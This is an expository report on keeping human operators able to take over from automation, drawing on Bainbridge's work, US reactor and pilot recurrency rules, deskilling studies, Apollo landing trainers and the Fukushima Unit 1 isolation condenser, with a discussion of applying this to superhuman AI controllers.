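# Human fallback for tasks no human operator ever performed

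## How automated plants keep people able to take over

In human fallback, people take over a function when an automated system fails, is switched off, or is no longer trusted. Nuclear plants, airliners and hospitals all depend on it to some degree, so their staff have to stay able to do work that a machine does most of the time.

Automatic controllers normally set the flow of feedwater, the water that a nuclear plant pumps into its steam generators to boil. Under the standard US retraining programme, a licensed reactor operator must still control it by hand once a year, on the plant or on a simulator. The exercise makes sense because people ran feedwater by hand before machines did, so instructors know what good control looks like and simulator builders know how the water level responds to a valve. Suppose the plant installs a learned controller, one whose behaviour comes from training on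 data or simulation rather than from rules written by engineers. It adjusts several hundred valves and pumps together, many times a second, and gets more out of the plant than any crew ever has. No person has run the plant that way, so it is unclear what the yearly exercise would consist of or who could grade it.

### Noticing, diagnosing, acting

An operator who takes over has to notice that something has gone wrong, work out what state the plant is in, and then act by hand to steady the process or shut it down. Noticing a problem requires attention and some idea of how the plant should behave. Diagnosing it requires knowledge of the process and of what it has been doing recently. Acting requires practised manual skill, above all a sense of how far to move a control and when.

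Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about the process industries, is the classic account of how automation weakens these abilities. Bainbridge argued that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator with an arbitrary collection of remaining jobs, including taking over in an emergency, for which they may have planned little support.

Manual skill suffers first. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and corrects, making the output swing around the target. Physical skills, especially timing, fade without use, so an expert who has spent a long time watching an automatic controller may perform like a novice when taking over. If he sets the process swinging, he cannot easily tell whether the fault or his own corrections are the cause. Something has usually gone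 wrong with the plant by the time a person has to step in, so the out-of-practice operator needs more skill than ordinary manual running required.

Knowledge of the process decays too. People easily recall what they use often, and they come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing what happens. They soon forget what they are taught in a classroom without practical exercises. When Bainbridge wrote, former manual operators were monitoring the automated systems. She reported a concern that those systems were "riding on their skills", which nobody could expect later operators to have.

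Her remark covers both deskilling, in which a person or workforce loses a skill through disuse, and never-skilling, in which a person fails to acquire a skill because automation did the work from the start of their training. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026), a paper on medical education, adds mis-skilling, in which a learner picks up a flawed skill that seems sound. A refresher course can restore a lost skill, but someone who never had the skill needs the whole course and a person competent to teach it.

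A manual operator also has short-lived knowledge of the plant's current state and where it is heading. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. An operator just summoned by an alarm lacks this knowledge, and if he must act quickly, he has very little information to go on.

Operators also have to notice when something is wrong. Vigilance experiments had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, but someone still has to notice when an alarm has failed. A good automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. Bainbridge's deeper objection concerned what this report calls checking skill, the ability to tell whether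 a result is right without being able to produce it. If a computer weighs more variables than a person can, and does so faster, the person monitoring it cannot check in real time that it is following its rules. They can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If the plant's owner installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the job, it is unclear what the person could base that judgement on, and Bainbridge called the monitoring task impossible.

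Bainbridge argued from earlier studies of skill, memory and attention, and ran no experiment of her own. She raised a concern about later generations of operators but had no data on them. She ended with an irony that is still a budgeting problem, which is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training because their operators hardly ever intervene.

### Three remedies and what each takes for granted

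Bainbridge first suggested letting the operator control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. She added that if this seemed laughable, the plant would have to provide simulator practice. Manual operation works only if people can do the task and the plant can tolerate their doing it less well than the machine for a while.

Simulator training doesn't endanger the plant, but it requires a valid model of the task. In Bainbridge's view, a crude simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but fast and accurate reactions need a high-fidelity one. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was slow to trust such models. According to the Federal Register (2001), before 1987 the NRC did not regard simulator experience as necessarily equivalent to experience on a real plant, because the technology had known problems and few simulators matched a particular plant. In 1987 it formalised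 a requirement that licence applicants carry out five significant manipulations of reactivity or power level on the plant itself.

The later rules rely much more on simulators, provided the plant's owner demonstrates their fidelity and maintains it for as long as they are in use. The NRC text tests fidelity by whether operators can complete significant control manipulations without exceptions to the procedures or departures from the planned scenario. The regulations as published by the US Government Publishing Office, GPO (2014), require the simulator to reproduce the expected plant response in normal running, in transients and in the accidents its builders designed it to simulate, so someone has to know what response to expect.

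That knowledge need not come from running the plant. Under Part 53, a newer licensing rule published in the eCFR (the online edition of federal regulations), a simulator may model the intended fuel load before anyone has fuelled the reactor. Operators can then train before the first startup, using a simulator based on calculations. Faults are harder to prepare for because, as Bainbridge pointed out, nobody can simulate an unknown fault, and nobody knows how the system would behave in some of the faults that engineers can predict. For such cases, she advised teaching general strategies instead of specific responses, and using the simulator for rare events that the trainer knows about and the trainee does not.

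Regulators add practice requirements, under which a person must do the work often enough, or pass a test by a certain date, to keep the right to do it. These requirements depend on an agreed standard of competent performance. An examiner can fail a pilot for a bad landing because pilots and engineers agree on what a good one is.

### The US rules for reactor operators and airline pilots

The law sets such requirements, with specific numbers, for both professions. eCFR's *Subpart F—Licenses* gives the full conditions for reactor operators, in sections 55.53 and 55.59 of Title 10. To keep an active licence, an operator at a power reactor must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter, a total of 56 or 60 hours. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of shift work under a qualified colleague's direction before resuming, including a complete tour of the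 plant and all the required shift handovers.

Those hours measure presence on the crew. Section 55.4, also in the eCFR, defines active performance in terms of a shift position that requires a licence. An operator could therefore meet the quota in a quarter when the automatic controllers ran smoothly and nobody touched a manual control.

Operators practise manual control during requalification training. They complete consecutive programmes of at most 24 months each, with a comprehensive written examination and an annual operating test. The standard programme lists 27 manipulations and plant events, and operators practise those that apply to their plant's design. Twelve are practised every year, including startup, shutdown, manual feedwater control, power changes of 10 percent or more by manual rod control, loss of coolant and loss of electrical power. The other fifteen are practised every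 two years and include control rods that will not move and the malfunction of an automatic system that affects reactivity. Operators may use a simulator for anything they do not do at the plant, and the Commission may approve a programme with a different structure in place of the list.

The rule for airline pilots is simpler. Section 121.439 of Title 14, in eCFR's *Pilot qualification*, requires anyone serving as a required pilot to have made three takeoffs and landings in that type of aeroplane in the preceding 90 days. Pilots may use a sufficiently advanced full flight simulator. A pilot who has not met the requirement must make three more takeoffs and landings under a check pilot, including a takeoff with a simulated failure of the most critical engine, an instrument landing approach to the lowest minimum the airline may use, and a landing to a full stop. The check pilot then certifies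 the pilot or asks for more manoeuvres.

That section does not require the pilot to switch the autopilot off. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, trace how this gap became a concern. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration, citing an increase in manual handling errors, encouraged airlines to include hand flying in line operations and training. A 2016 audit by the Department of Transportation's Inspector General concluded that the agency had no procedure for ensuring that pilots who work with automation stay proficient at hand flying, and could not readily determine how often they did it. Landings are easy to count, but the count is a poor measure of the skill a pilot would need without the automation. Gan and Gan use the same rules as a starting point for calculating how large a skill reserve to keep, meaning the human ability an organisation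 has available when its automation fails.

### What pilots keep and what they lose

Bainbridge had expected both manual skills and knowledge to fade. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested the two separately in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. Sixteen working Boeing 747-400 pilots, with an average of 17,844 flying hours, flew a full simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center in sessions totalling about five hours. They flew an arrival, an approach and a missed approach (the climb away from an abandoned landing) with varying amounts of automation. A second pilot carried out routine tasks on request but offered no advice.

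Pilots retained their hand-flying skills fairly well, though only two of the 16 said they ever practised with all the automatic flying aids off. During the arrival, they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed in 8 percent of assignments on autopilot, 23 percent when steering by hand to the computer's cues, and 15 percent when steering by hand on raw instruments. None of these differences was statistically significant, as one might expect with so few pilots. Pilots did worse on the missed approach, which happens fast. In one of the two hand-flown conditions, they missed 12 of 32 speed assignments. Casner and colleagues described the overall loss as a degree of rustiness.

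The pilots had more trouble with navigation. Without the flight management computer, which normally follows the route and shows the aircraft's position on a map, they had to navigate by radio beacon. All 16 had learned to do this in their early training, but none still practised it. Fifteen tuned the beacon correctly, so they remembered how the equipment worked, but they did less well at keeping track of the flight. Seven misjudged the point for abandoning the approach, six failed to fly the published heading afterwards, and three descended below the permitted minimum. Only one of the 16 made none of the listed errors.

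The researchers also disabled the automatic fault warnings and introduced three instrument failures. The pilots almost always noticed a failure, which is the first part of a takeover, but they did worse at the later parts. For example, every pilot remarked that something was wrong with the altimeter. Only 11 of them cross-checked the other altimeters, and 12 followed the faulty one until they were more than 300 feet off their assigned altitude. When all the airspeed readings were wrong at the same time, 15 of the 16 pilots flew on until the stall warning sounded. Half the pilots resolved the problem within two warnings, and the other half went through between four and thirteen.

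Pilots who reported some practice with puzzling instruments in their airline's recurrent training did no better on any of the three failures, possibly because airlines rehearse only a few familiar faults. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more often from the flight made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Casner and colleagues took this as a sign that following along closely while the computer navigates may preserve the skill, though they doubted how much people can improve at watching a machine that seldom fails. A correlation among 16 pilots can't establish whether wandering thoughts led to the errors or the reverse.

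The study's participants were also volunteers on a single aircraft type, and nobody had tested them before their years with automation, so the study cannot show how much skill any of them had lost. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots that supports the finding about recent practice. In that study, recent flying predicted performance on a manual approach more strongly than total experience did. Casner and colleagues give the most important qualification themselves. Every pilot in their sample had first learned to fly on raw instruments, and they warned that a change in early training could invalidate their findings. They studied deskilling, and their sample did not include the generation Bainbridge worried about.

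### Colonoscopy with the aid switched off

A more recent and more disputed case comes from colonoscopy, where software marks suspected growths on the screen while the endoscopist examines the bowel. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors performed without the software once they had grown used to it. The study compared unaided examinations by 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648). The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage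 points, and an association remained after adjustment for other factors.

That is a large fall in three months, but it may have causes other than lost skill. The study did not randomly assign examinations to the period before or after. A 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion*, lists trends over time, a changed mix of patients and seasonal variation as possible explanations. Its search found no other direct evidence of clinical deskilling. Gan and Gan add that doctors may have put in less effort when the software was off. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, also cautioned against blaming AI alone, in expert reactions published by Science Media Centre Spain as *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

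A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before the software was introduced, while they used it, and after it was removed. Among the six experienced doctors, the share of examinations in which they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more went from 28.3 percent to 26.7 and then 27.2. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with the software and was 36.3 percent after its removal, which after adjustment was no significant change from the start. Three of those seven performed 25 or fewer examinations after the removal, so the trial could easily have missed a modest effect.

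The two results may both be right. Budzyń and colleagues measured unaided work while the doctors were still using the software on other patients. Pedersen and colleagues measured it after the doctors had permanently stopped using the software, when every examination gave them unaided practice, and they suggest that the loss may be temporary. The first situation is more relevant to human fallback, because automation usually fails while people are routinely relying on it, and those who take over don't get weeks of unaided work first.

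Colonoscopy offers mild reassurance about never-skilling. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) looked back at the independent work of six endoscopists and found better quality measures among those who had trained with the software. The sample is very small. More importantly, trainees using this software still steer the instrument, search the bowel and remove the polyp, so the machine doesn't take over the work in the way Bainbridge feared. Experiments on programmers come closer to her concern because programmers can hand over the whole task.

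### Four situations and three aims

All of this evidence comes from tasks that someone could do unaided. Some automated systems now perform tasks beyond any person's unaided ability, and how well each remedy works there depends on the case.

| Situation | Example | What preparation takes |
|---|---|---|
| A skill that has lapsed | A captain who once navigated by radio beacon and no longer practises | Refresher practice; all three remedies apply |
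| A skill this person never learned but others have | A new pilot who has only ever followed a computed route | Full training, while teachers remain |
| An unprecedented task that people could learn | The first startup of a new kind of reactor | A valid simulator; no one can teach from experience |
| A task beyond human reach | Stopping a reactor fault that develops within seconds | No human practice suffices; the response must be automatic |

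An unprecedented task is one that no person has yet performed, whether or not people could learn it. A task is beyond human reach if no amount of training would let people perform it at the required speed, scale or quality. The two can look the same because no one has done either. Speed is the easiest limit to establish, since engineers can compare the time a fault allows with the time a person needs to react. If the machine's advantage is quality, finding out whether people could match it may take a serious attempt to train them. A task can also move down the table when the last people with the skill retire. Their successors have manuals and recordings but no teacher, so they are not much better off than the first crew of a new machine.

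How much this matters depends on what the fallback has to achieve. The goal can be full performance, where people do the machine's work as well as the machine did. It can be reduced service, where the plant runs slower or a clinic sees fewer patients. Or it can be only a safe state, a condition such as shutdown or reduced output that a system can stay in without causing harm.

Bainbridge sorted processes by how much time they allow for a response and how much it costs to stop them. If shutdown is simple and cheap, she wrote, it should be automatic. If the process can wait several minutes, a person can work out what is happening and shut it down by hand. If a failure develops somewhat faster, operators can use practiced responses to gain time, provided they rehearse them often on a good simulator. Failures that develop within a few seconds require a reliable automatic response, whatever it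 costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argued, the process should not be built. Aircraft are an awkward case because they cannot be shut down in flight, so a person or an automatic system has to keep flying them until they land.

Lowering the goal can therefore make a human takeover possible. Even if no training would enable a crew to match a learned controller's output, the crew might still be able to run the plant at half that output, using methods operators already know, or shut it down. A stopped plant can still need attention. Loss of shutdown cooling, for example, is one of the events that US reactor operators rehearse every two years.

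## The Apollo landing, practised before anyone had made one

Apollo astronauts learned to land on the Moon before anyone had done it. Aircraft pilots get much of their training in real flights. But the NASA history *Where No Man Has Gone Before* points out that liftoff commits a space crew to the whole mission, so the crew must be proficient in every expected operation on launch day. NASA landed six crews between 1969 and 1972, and each commander flew the last part of the landing by hand.

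### What the commander took over

The lunar module carried two astronauts from lunar orbit to the surface on a single rocket engine. The Moon has no air for wings or rotors to work in, so the engine's thrust had to hold the craft up. To move sideways, the pilot used small thrusters to tilt the craft so that some of the engine's thrust pushed it in that direction.

A guidance computer flew most of the descent, setting the thrust and tilt and steering towards a target on the surface. A scale on the commander's window showed him the computer's predicted landing point, and he could shift the target with his hand controller. The computer could also have completed the landing by itself. *Unconventional, Contrary, and Ugly* (Matranga, Ottinger and colleagues, 2005), a history by engineers who worked on the trainers, quotes Neil Armstrong, the commander of Apollo 11, on the computer's main disadvantage,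 that it could not pick a good landing spot.

That mattered on the first landing, in July 1969. Jones (1995) reconstructs the final minutes in *The First Lunar Landing*, an annotated transcript of the descent. The computer was steering the craft toward the slope of a crater about 165 metres across, in a field of rocks up to two or three metres in size. Armstrong took manual control somewhere between 540 and 400 feet up. His crewmate Buzz Aldrin, who was reading out speeds and altitudes, later said they had planned to take over at 500 feet anyway. The craft was leaning back about 18 degrees to brake. Armstrong reduced the lean to about 5 degrees, kept most of his forward speed of 58 feet per second and passed the crater. He then leaned the craft back 16 degrees to slow down and found a smoother area. Below 100 feet the engine blew a sheet of dust across the ground, and he had trouble judging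 his sideways drift through it. He touched down 2 minutes and 18 seconds after taking over.

Even then, the computer adjusted the engine to control the rate of descent and fired the thrusters to hold whatever tilt Armstrong commanded. As the human fallback, he handled the part of the landing that the automation did badly, choosing the spot and managing the horizontal speed. The fallback for a failure of the main computer was a second machine, a simpler guidance system meant mainly for getting the crew back to orbit.

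### Imitating lunar gravity on Earth

Experience of hovering on Earth gives a pilot the wrong sense of how far to tilt. Suppose a craft of mass *m* hovers at a constant height with its thrust *T* tilted at an angle θ from the vertical. The upward part of the thrust has to balance the weight, so *T* cos θ = *mg*, where *g* is local gravity. The sideways part accelerates the craft, so *T* sin θ = *ma*. Dividing the second equation by the first gives

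*a* = *g* tan θ.

A helicopter that tilts 5 degrees on Earth accelerates sideways at 9.8 × tan 5°, or about 0.86 metres per second squared. Lunar gravity is about 1.62 metres per second squared, so the same acceleration on the Moon needs a tilt of about 28 degrees. A pilot braking at that rate from Armstrong's speed of 58 feet per second would stop in about 20 seconds. If he tilted only 5 degrees, as he would on Earth, he would need about two minutes and travel more than a kilometre.

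Engineers at NASA's Flight Research Center in California and at the aircraft maker Bell Aerosystems began looking for a way to practise a Moon landing in 1961, before NASA had decided what kind of craft would land. Ken Levin, who led the work at Bell, thought analysis could predict how low gravity would affect a machine but not how it would affect the pilot. Both groups ruled out helicopters, partly because a rotor's thrust tilts with the craft, which makes the large tilt angles of a lunar landing impractical. For a valid simulation, Bell required the trainer to behave as if it were in a vacuum, reproduce lunar gravity, and match the lander's ratios of control torque to rotational inertia and of thrust to mass.

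The result was the Lunar Landing Research Vehicle (LLRV), an open metal frame around a downward-pointing jet engine mounted in gimbals, pivots that let the engine stay vertical while the frame tilted around it. The pilot climbed to 200 or 300 feet on the jet and then engaged the lunar mode. According to NASA's *Lunar Landing Research Vehicle*, the onboard computers weighed the vehicle, reduced the jet's thrust to five-sixths of that weight and unlocked the gimbals. Two rockets on the frame supported the remaining sixth. NASA's *The Last 300 Feet to the Moon* adds that 16 small thrusters controlled the tilt.

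Because the jet stayed vertical, it held up most of the weight without pushing the vehicle sideways. Only the rockets tilted with the frame. Their upward thrust had to balance the remaining sixth of the weight, so at a tilt angle of θ the sideways acceleration was (*g*/6) tan θ, as it would be on the Moon. The pilot therefore had to tilt the vehicle as far as he would on the Moon to get the same sideways acceleration.

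Bell built two of these vehicles and then three Lunar Landing Training Vehicles (LLTVs), which imitated the lunar module more closely. NASA also had a cheaper and safer trainer at its Langley center in Virginia, a mock-up hung from a large gantry by cables that took up five-sixths of its weight to simulate lunar gravity. But David Scott, who commanded Apollo 15, told Jones that practising on it was "negative training". He said a pilot in free flight expected a response within roughly 0.2 to 0.5 seconds of moving the controls, and the swinging cable added just enough delay to confuse him.

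### How much they practised, and what it cost

NASA's *50 Years Ago: On The Way to the Moon* counts 21 flights by Armstrong in the LLRV and another 8 in the LLTV in June 1969. NASA's *50 Years Ago: The Lunar Landing Training Vehicle* quotes his own figures of more than 30 flights and 50 to 60 practice landings. He spent far longer, 285 hours, in stationary lunar module simulators.

Armstrong said the lunar module flew "very much like" the trainer, on a final path very much like those he had practised. Years later he told Jones that the module actually flew better, "fortunately". He thought the stationary simulator had also worked very well. The free-flying trainer added a real view of the ground and the knowledge that a pilot could not press a reset button after a mistake. It also taught him to judge time. At a review in January 1970, he said the time limit had not really worried him, because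 he knew what 10 or 20 seconds meant in flight (minutes excerpted in the Go For Lunar Landing Conference's *Lunar Landing Research and Training Vehicles*, 2008).

Three of the five vehicles crashed, but all three pilots survived. Armstrong ejected from an LLRV in May 1968 after it lost the helium pressure that fed its control thrusters. In December that year, wind shear overpowered an LLTV, and the pilot, Joe Algranti, ejected with less than a second to spare. An electrical failure destroyed another LLTV in January 1971.

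The 1970 review, held after two crashes and two successful Moon landings, considered whether further training was worth the danger. Armstrong compared the trainer to an insurance policy whose premiums had occasionally been excessive, and argued that NASA should keep using it. Pete Conrad, the commander of Apollo 12, pointed out that each new commander would be making his first landing, at a harder site than the last. The following month Robert Gilruth, who ran the Houston space center, confirmed that training would continue, with at least 22 flights for every commander and backup commander. After the third crash, the crews of the last three missions shared one vehicle.

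The people best placed to judge clearly thought the trainer was worth the risk. NASA's *The Lunar Landing Training Vehicle* claims that successful landings would have been impossible without the practice, but the evidence doesn't support that. It consists of six successful landings and testimony from people inside the programme, and no commander attempted a landing without the training. Matranga and colleagues, who had reason to favour their own machine, concede that it is impossible to say whether Armstrong would have succeeded without it.

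Six landings are also too few to show whether trained commanders did better than the computer would have done, let alone how much of their success came from the LLTV. Six successes in six attempts are compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a true failure rate as high as 39 percent. Armstrong cited a 1968 study which estimated that the lunar module would overturn in 7 percent of automatic landings. At that rate, the chance of six automatic landings all staying upright would be about 65 percent. Armstrong's and Scott's detailed comparisons are more useful, because they identify what was accurate or inaccurate about each trainer.

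### The alarms that Mission Control had already seen

The simulators also trained the people on the ground. Late in the preparations, NASA linked the spacecraft simulators to Mission Control in Houston so that crews and flight controllers could work through emergencies together, with instructors choosing the faults.

In the final simulation before Apollo 11, Scott and fellow astronaut James Irwin were in the lunar module simulator when its computer displayed a 1201 program alarm. Mission Control aborted the landing. According to Jones, who draws on flight director Gene Kranz's memoir, the abort was unnecessary. Aldrin recalled that after such alarms came up in training, Kranz told his team to study them.

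During the real descent, at about 33,500 feet, the computer displayed a 1202 alarm, which signalled an overload. The crew had not seen this alarm in simulations, and Armstrong asked Houston what it meant. According to the transcript's timings, Houston told them they could continue about half a minute after his first report. Steve Bales, a 26-year-old guidance specialist, had worked out that the computer was dropping low-priority work and still doing the calculations the landing needed. When a 1201 alarm appeared at about 3,000 feet, Houston told the crew within seconds that it was the same type and they should carry on.

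The controllers had learned to judge whether the computer could still be trusted, though none of them could have done its calculations in its place. In a simulator they could call an unnecessary abort and lose an afternoon at most, but the same mistake in July would have prevented the landing. The preparation had gaps, though. Nobody had told Aldrin what the controllers had learned, and he was, in his words, "very much in the dark" when the alarms began. He also could not remember a simulation with the kind of intermittent radio contact that distracted him during the real descent.

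The training may even have helped cause the alarms. The crew had set a radar switch to a position that flooded the computer with useless data and overloaded it. Paul Fjeld, a contributor to Jones's transcript, believes that they were following their training when they set it. If he is right, the crew learned both the mistaken switch setting and the response to the alarms in rehearsal. Armstrong said that crews were ready to abort in simulations, because instructors gave them so many failures, but were determined to land in the real descent.

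### What a simulator of an AI's task would need

NASA could build a good trainer because engineers already knew the relevant physics, including lunar gravity and the properties of the lander. Uncrewed probes had also landed softly and photographed the surface. Armstrong was surprised mainly by things the simulators had left out, such as the moving dust.

A simulator could meet this condition if a superhuman AI controls a physical process that engineers understand. The AI's developers may already have one, since some learned controllers are trained in simulation, and operators could practise on the same model. However, a flaw in the model that misled the AI might mislead the operators in the same way. Records of the AI's operation could help correct the model, but they mostly show how the process responds to the AI's actions. A human crew would act differently, and the simulator would have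 to predict the effects of their actions accurately too. For work such as negotiation, where the result depends on how other people react, there are no equations comparable to those for a hovering spacecraft.

The landing was also within human reaction speed, partly because engineers had fitted the controls to people. In early tests at Bell, a test pilot flew simulated landings while the team looked for control settings that gave a quick response without making him overcorrect. An AI's task may never have been fitted to people this way. A simulator can't make trainees react faster, but it can run the task in slow motion, which may help them understand what the AI is doing. It can also show, at little cost, that they could never take over at full speed.

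The commanders were experienced pilots, most of them test pilots. Most were used to winged aircraft and had the wrong instincts for hovering, so NASA required everyone to train in helicopters before flying the LLRV or LLTV. They had to adapt an existing skill to lunar gravity, which is much easier than learning to fly from scratch. NASA also kept the new part of the task small by testing most of the procedures on earlier missions. Armstrong said his crew accepted those results and concentrated on what nobody had done.

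People who had run a plant by conventional methods might bring similar skills to a simulator of how an AI runs it. A simulator alone can't supply that background. If automation has meant that workers never learned the ordinary version of the job, they will have further to go in training than the astronauts did. Some AI tasks may have no ordinary version to practise first.

Apollo's instructors could also recognise a good landing. The craft had to come down slowly, upright and on reasonably level ground. A simulator of a superhuman AI's task could score a trainee's results if its builders could define success, but the instructors might not be able to explain why one action worked better than another. The astronauts also didn't have to match a superhuman machine, because they were better than the computer at choosing where to land. Where people cannot match the AI, a simulator would have to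 train them to provide a reduced service or bring the system to a safe state instead.

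## The backup cooling system at Fukushima Unit 1

Unlike the Apollo commanders, who rehearsed a landing that nobody had made, the operators on shift at Unit 1 of Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station had never run their reactor's backup cooling system before 11 March 2011. A person could start or stop it with one valve, and the manuals explained how. After an earthquake and a tsunami that day, it was the only cooling they could hope for. The operators spent the evening trying to find out whether it was working, while the managers directing the emergency response believed it was.

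### How the isolation condenser works

A reactor goes on producing heat after it shuts down, because the fission products in its fuel keep decaying. Unlike most systems that remove this heat, the isolation condenser does not need electric pumps. Steam rises from the reactor to a tank of water higher in the building, where it passes through tubes and condenses as it gives up its heat. The condensed water runs back down to the reactor by gravity. The water in the tank gradually boils off through two vents in the outside wall. Unit 1 had two of these circuits, A and B, each with about 100 cubic metres of usable water, enough for at least six hours. The condenser cannot replace water the reactor has already lost.

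*Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, a chapter of the interim report by the Japanese government's investigation committee, describes the valves. Each circuit had four motor-driven valves, two inside the containment (the steel vessel around the reactor) and two outside. On standby, three were open. Operators started and stopped circuit A by opening and closing the fourth, valve 3A, on the return pipe outside the containment.

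The pipes carried reactor steam out of the containment, so a break in one could release radioactive material. Designers therefore added a circuit to detect breaks. It compared the pressure on the outer and inner sides of a bend in the pipe, because the difference grows when steam rushes towards a leak. A direct current normally flowed through the circuit. If one pressure exceeded three times the other, the current stopped, a relay released and motors closed every open valve. Losing the direct-current supply also stopped the current, so flooding the batteries triggered the same response.

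The motors needed power as well, and a valve took 20 to 30 seconds to close. The inner valves ran on alternating current and the outer ones on direct current. If a motor lost power while closing its valve, the valve stayed partly open. The final position of each valve therefore depended on the order in which the water knocked out the power supplies. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), later found one outer valve on circuit B completely closed, although the crew had left it open. The inner valves were somewhere between open and closed.

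### The afternoon and evening of 11 March

The reactor shut down automatically when the earthquake struck at 14:46. The station lost its outside power supply, and emergency diesel generators took over. At about 14:52 rising pressure in the reactor started both condenser circuits automatically. They cooled the reactor so fast that the crew expected to exceed the cooling limit of 55°C per hour, which protects it from thermal stress. At about 15:03 the crew closed both return valves, as their procedures required. They decided one circuit was enough, and from 15:17 they opened and closed valve 3A three times to hold the pressure between 6 and 7 megapascals.

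The tsunami flooded the generators and the electrical panels. At about 15:37 Unit 1 lost all alternating current and, at almost the same time, its direct current. The lamps that showed the valve positions went out. The committee found that the crew could not remember whether valve 3A was open or closed when the power failed. They had also not yet realised that a loss of power would make the other valves close. Pressure records suggest that 3A was closed, because the pressure had just begun to rise.

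TEPCO's later interviews complicate the finding about memory. *『1 号機非常用復水器(IC)の操作』に対する回答* (2015), TEPCO's reply to questions from a technical committee in Niigata prefecture, reports that the operator who had worked the valve said aloud that the power failed after he closed it. His colleagues were trying to work out why the power had gone and may not have registered this. The shift supervisor did not recall hearing it. He asked a senior colleague about the valve, who did not know, but he never asked the operator. The question from Niigata referred to two operators who knew that valve 3A was closed when the power failed, so apparently someone in the room could have told him.

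The crew read their emergency procedures by flashlight. These were written for operators who could read the instruments and work the control panel. The separate procedures for severe accidents dealt only with faults that began inside the plant, and none covered the loss of both AC and DC power, so the crew had to improvise.

A water-level gauge started working again at 16:42. It showed the level falling by 60 centimetres before the reading disappeared at 16:56. The crew took this as a sign that the condenser might not be working, and by about 17:30 they had a diesel-driven fire pump ready as another source of water. Some of them set out to check the level in the condenser tank, but they turned back at the doors of the reactor building at about 17:50 because the radiation exceeded their meter's maximum reading.

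At 18:18 the crew noticed that two green lamps had lit, perhaps because some wet batteries had partly dried out. The lamps showed that both outer valves on circuit A were closed. One of those valves should have been open, so the crew now suspected that the automatic closing signal had shut it. They opened both valves, hoping that the inner ones were not completely shut, and went outside to look for steam. They saw a little above the roof, then none. Fearing that the tank was running dry and that hot steam might burst the tubes, they closed valve 3A again at 18:25.

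By about 21:30 the operators had checked the procedures and learned that the tank could last for hours without refilling. They opened valve 3A again and heard a noise like escaping steam, which soon stopped.

### What the crew had practised

According to the committee, nobody on the Unit 1 shift had experienced the condenser in operation before the earthquake. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a US industry body, reviewed the accident at TEPCO's request. Its *Lessons Learned from the Nuclear Accident at the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station* (2012) found that few of the wider staff had operated the system or seen it run. A shift supervisor with 25 years' experience said he had never seen it in operation and believed that nobody had used it during his career. The popular claim that no one on the site had ever seen it run goes further than either report.

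Staff tested the condenser's valves periodically. Such a test can confirm that a valve moves, but operators do not learn from it how the system looks or sounds when it is removing heat.

Simulator training could not prepare Unit 1 operators to use the isolation condenser, because they trained on a simulator of Unit 4, a different design without one. They also followed Unit 4's procedures when they rehearsed a blackout. They learned about the condenser in the classroom and on the job, from materials that INPO judged too shallow to explain what would happen if direct current failed. Under the US rules, operators rehearse a loss of electrical power every year, but this would have helped Unit 1 operators little if they rehearsed on the Unit 4 simulator.

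TEPCO has disputed that poor training caused the confusion. In *1号機ＩＣ作動状況に対する認識等*, a reply to its critics, it cites the courses and on-the-job instruction that staff received. It also argues that it was realistically difficult for anyone to know the valve positions, because both power supplies were lost almost at once and the lamps were dark.

### Why it took so long to see that cooling had stopped

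TEPCO's point about the lamps is strong, and a comparison with Unit 2 supports it. The same crew ran both reactors from one control room. Unit 2 had a steam-driven cooling system of the same type as Unit 4's, so it should have been more familiar from the simulator. Yet after the blackout, the crew could not tell whether that system was running either. They confirmed it was running some hours later, when operators reached an instrument rack in the reactor building and read the pressures. Practice on the right simulator would not by itself have been enough for the Unit 1 crew to know whether their valves were open.

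Some of the information they wanted was available outside the control room. *The Damage and Accident Responses at the Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, a chapter of the Investigation Committee's final report, describes reactor pressure gauges in each reactor building that needed no electricity. But to read them, someone had to walk through dark, partly flooded buildings during aftershocks and tsunami warnings.

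The condenser's steam could also have shown whether it was working. Some of the crew had heard from older colleagues that a working condenser blew steam sideways out of its vents with a roar, and that static electricity made the steam flash blue. The committee found that the crew did not think of checking the steam until 18:18, and named their lack of experience and training as one of the main reasons. When they did check, they looked from a spot where the building hid the vents.

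Other accounts suggest that the crew did question the condenser. INPO says that the operators asked the site's emergency centre to look at the vents, and that staff there reported steam, although the condenser may not have been working at the time. Yasunobu Takinami, who interviewed Ikuo Izawa, the shift supervisor for Units 1 and 2, concluded that the operators doubted the condenser, listened for its noise and tried to see its steam. Inexperience may have affected how people interpreted what they saw more than whether they questioned the system. A little steam would probably not have reassured someone who had watched the condenser at full power.

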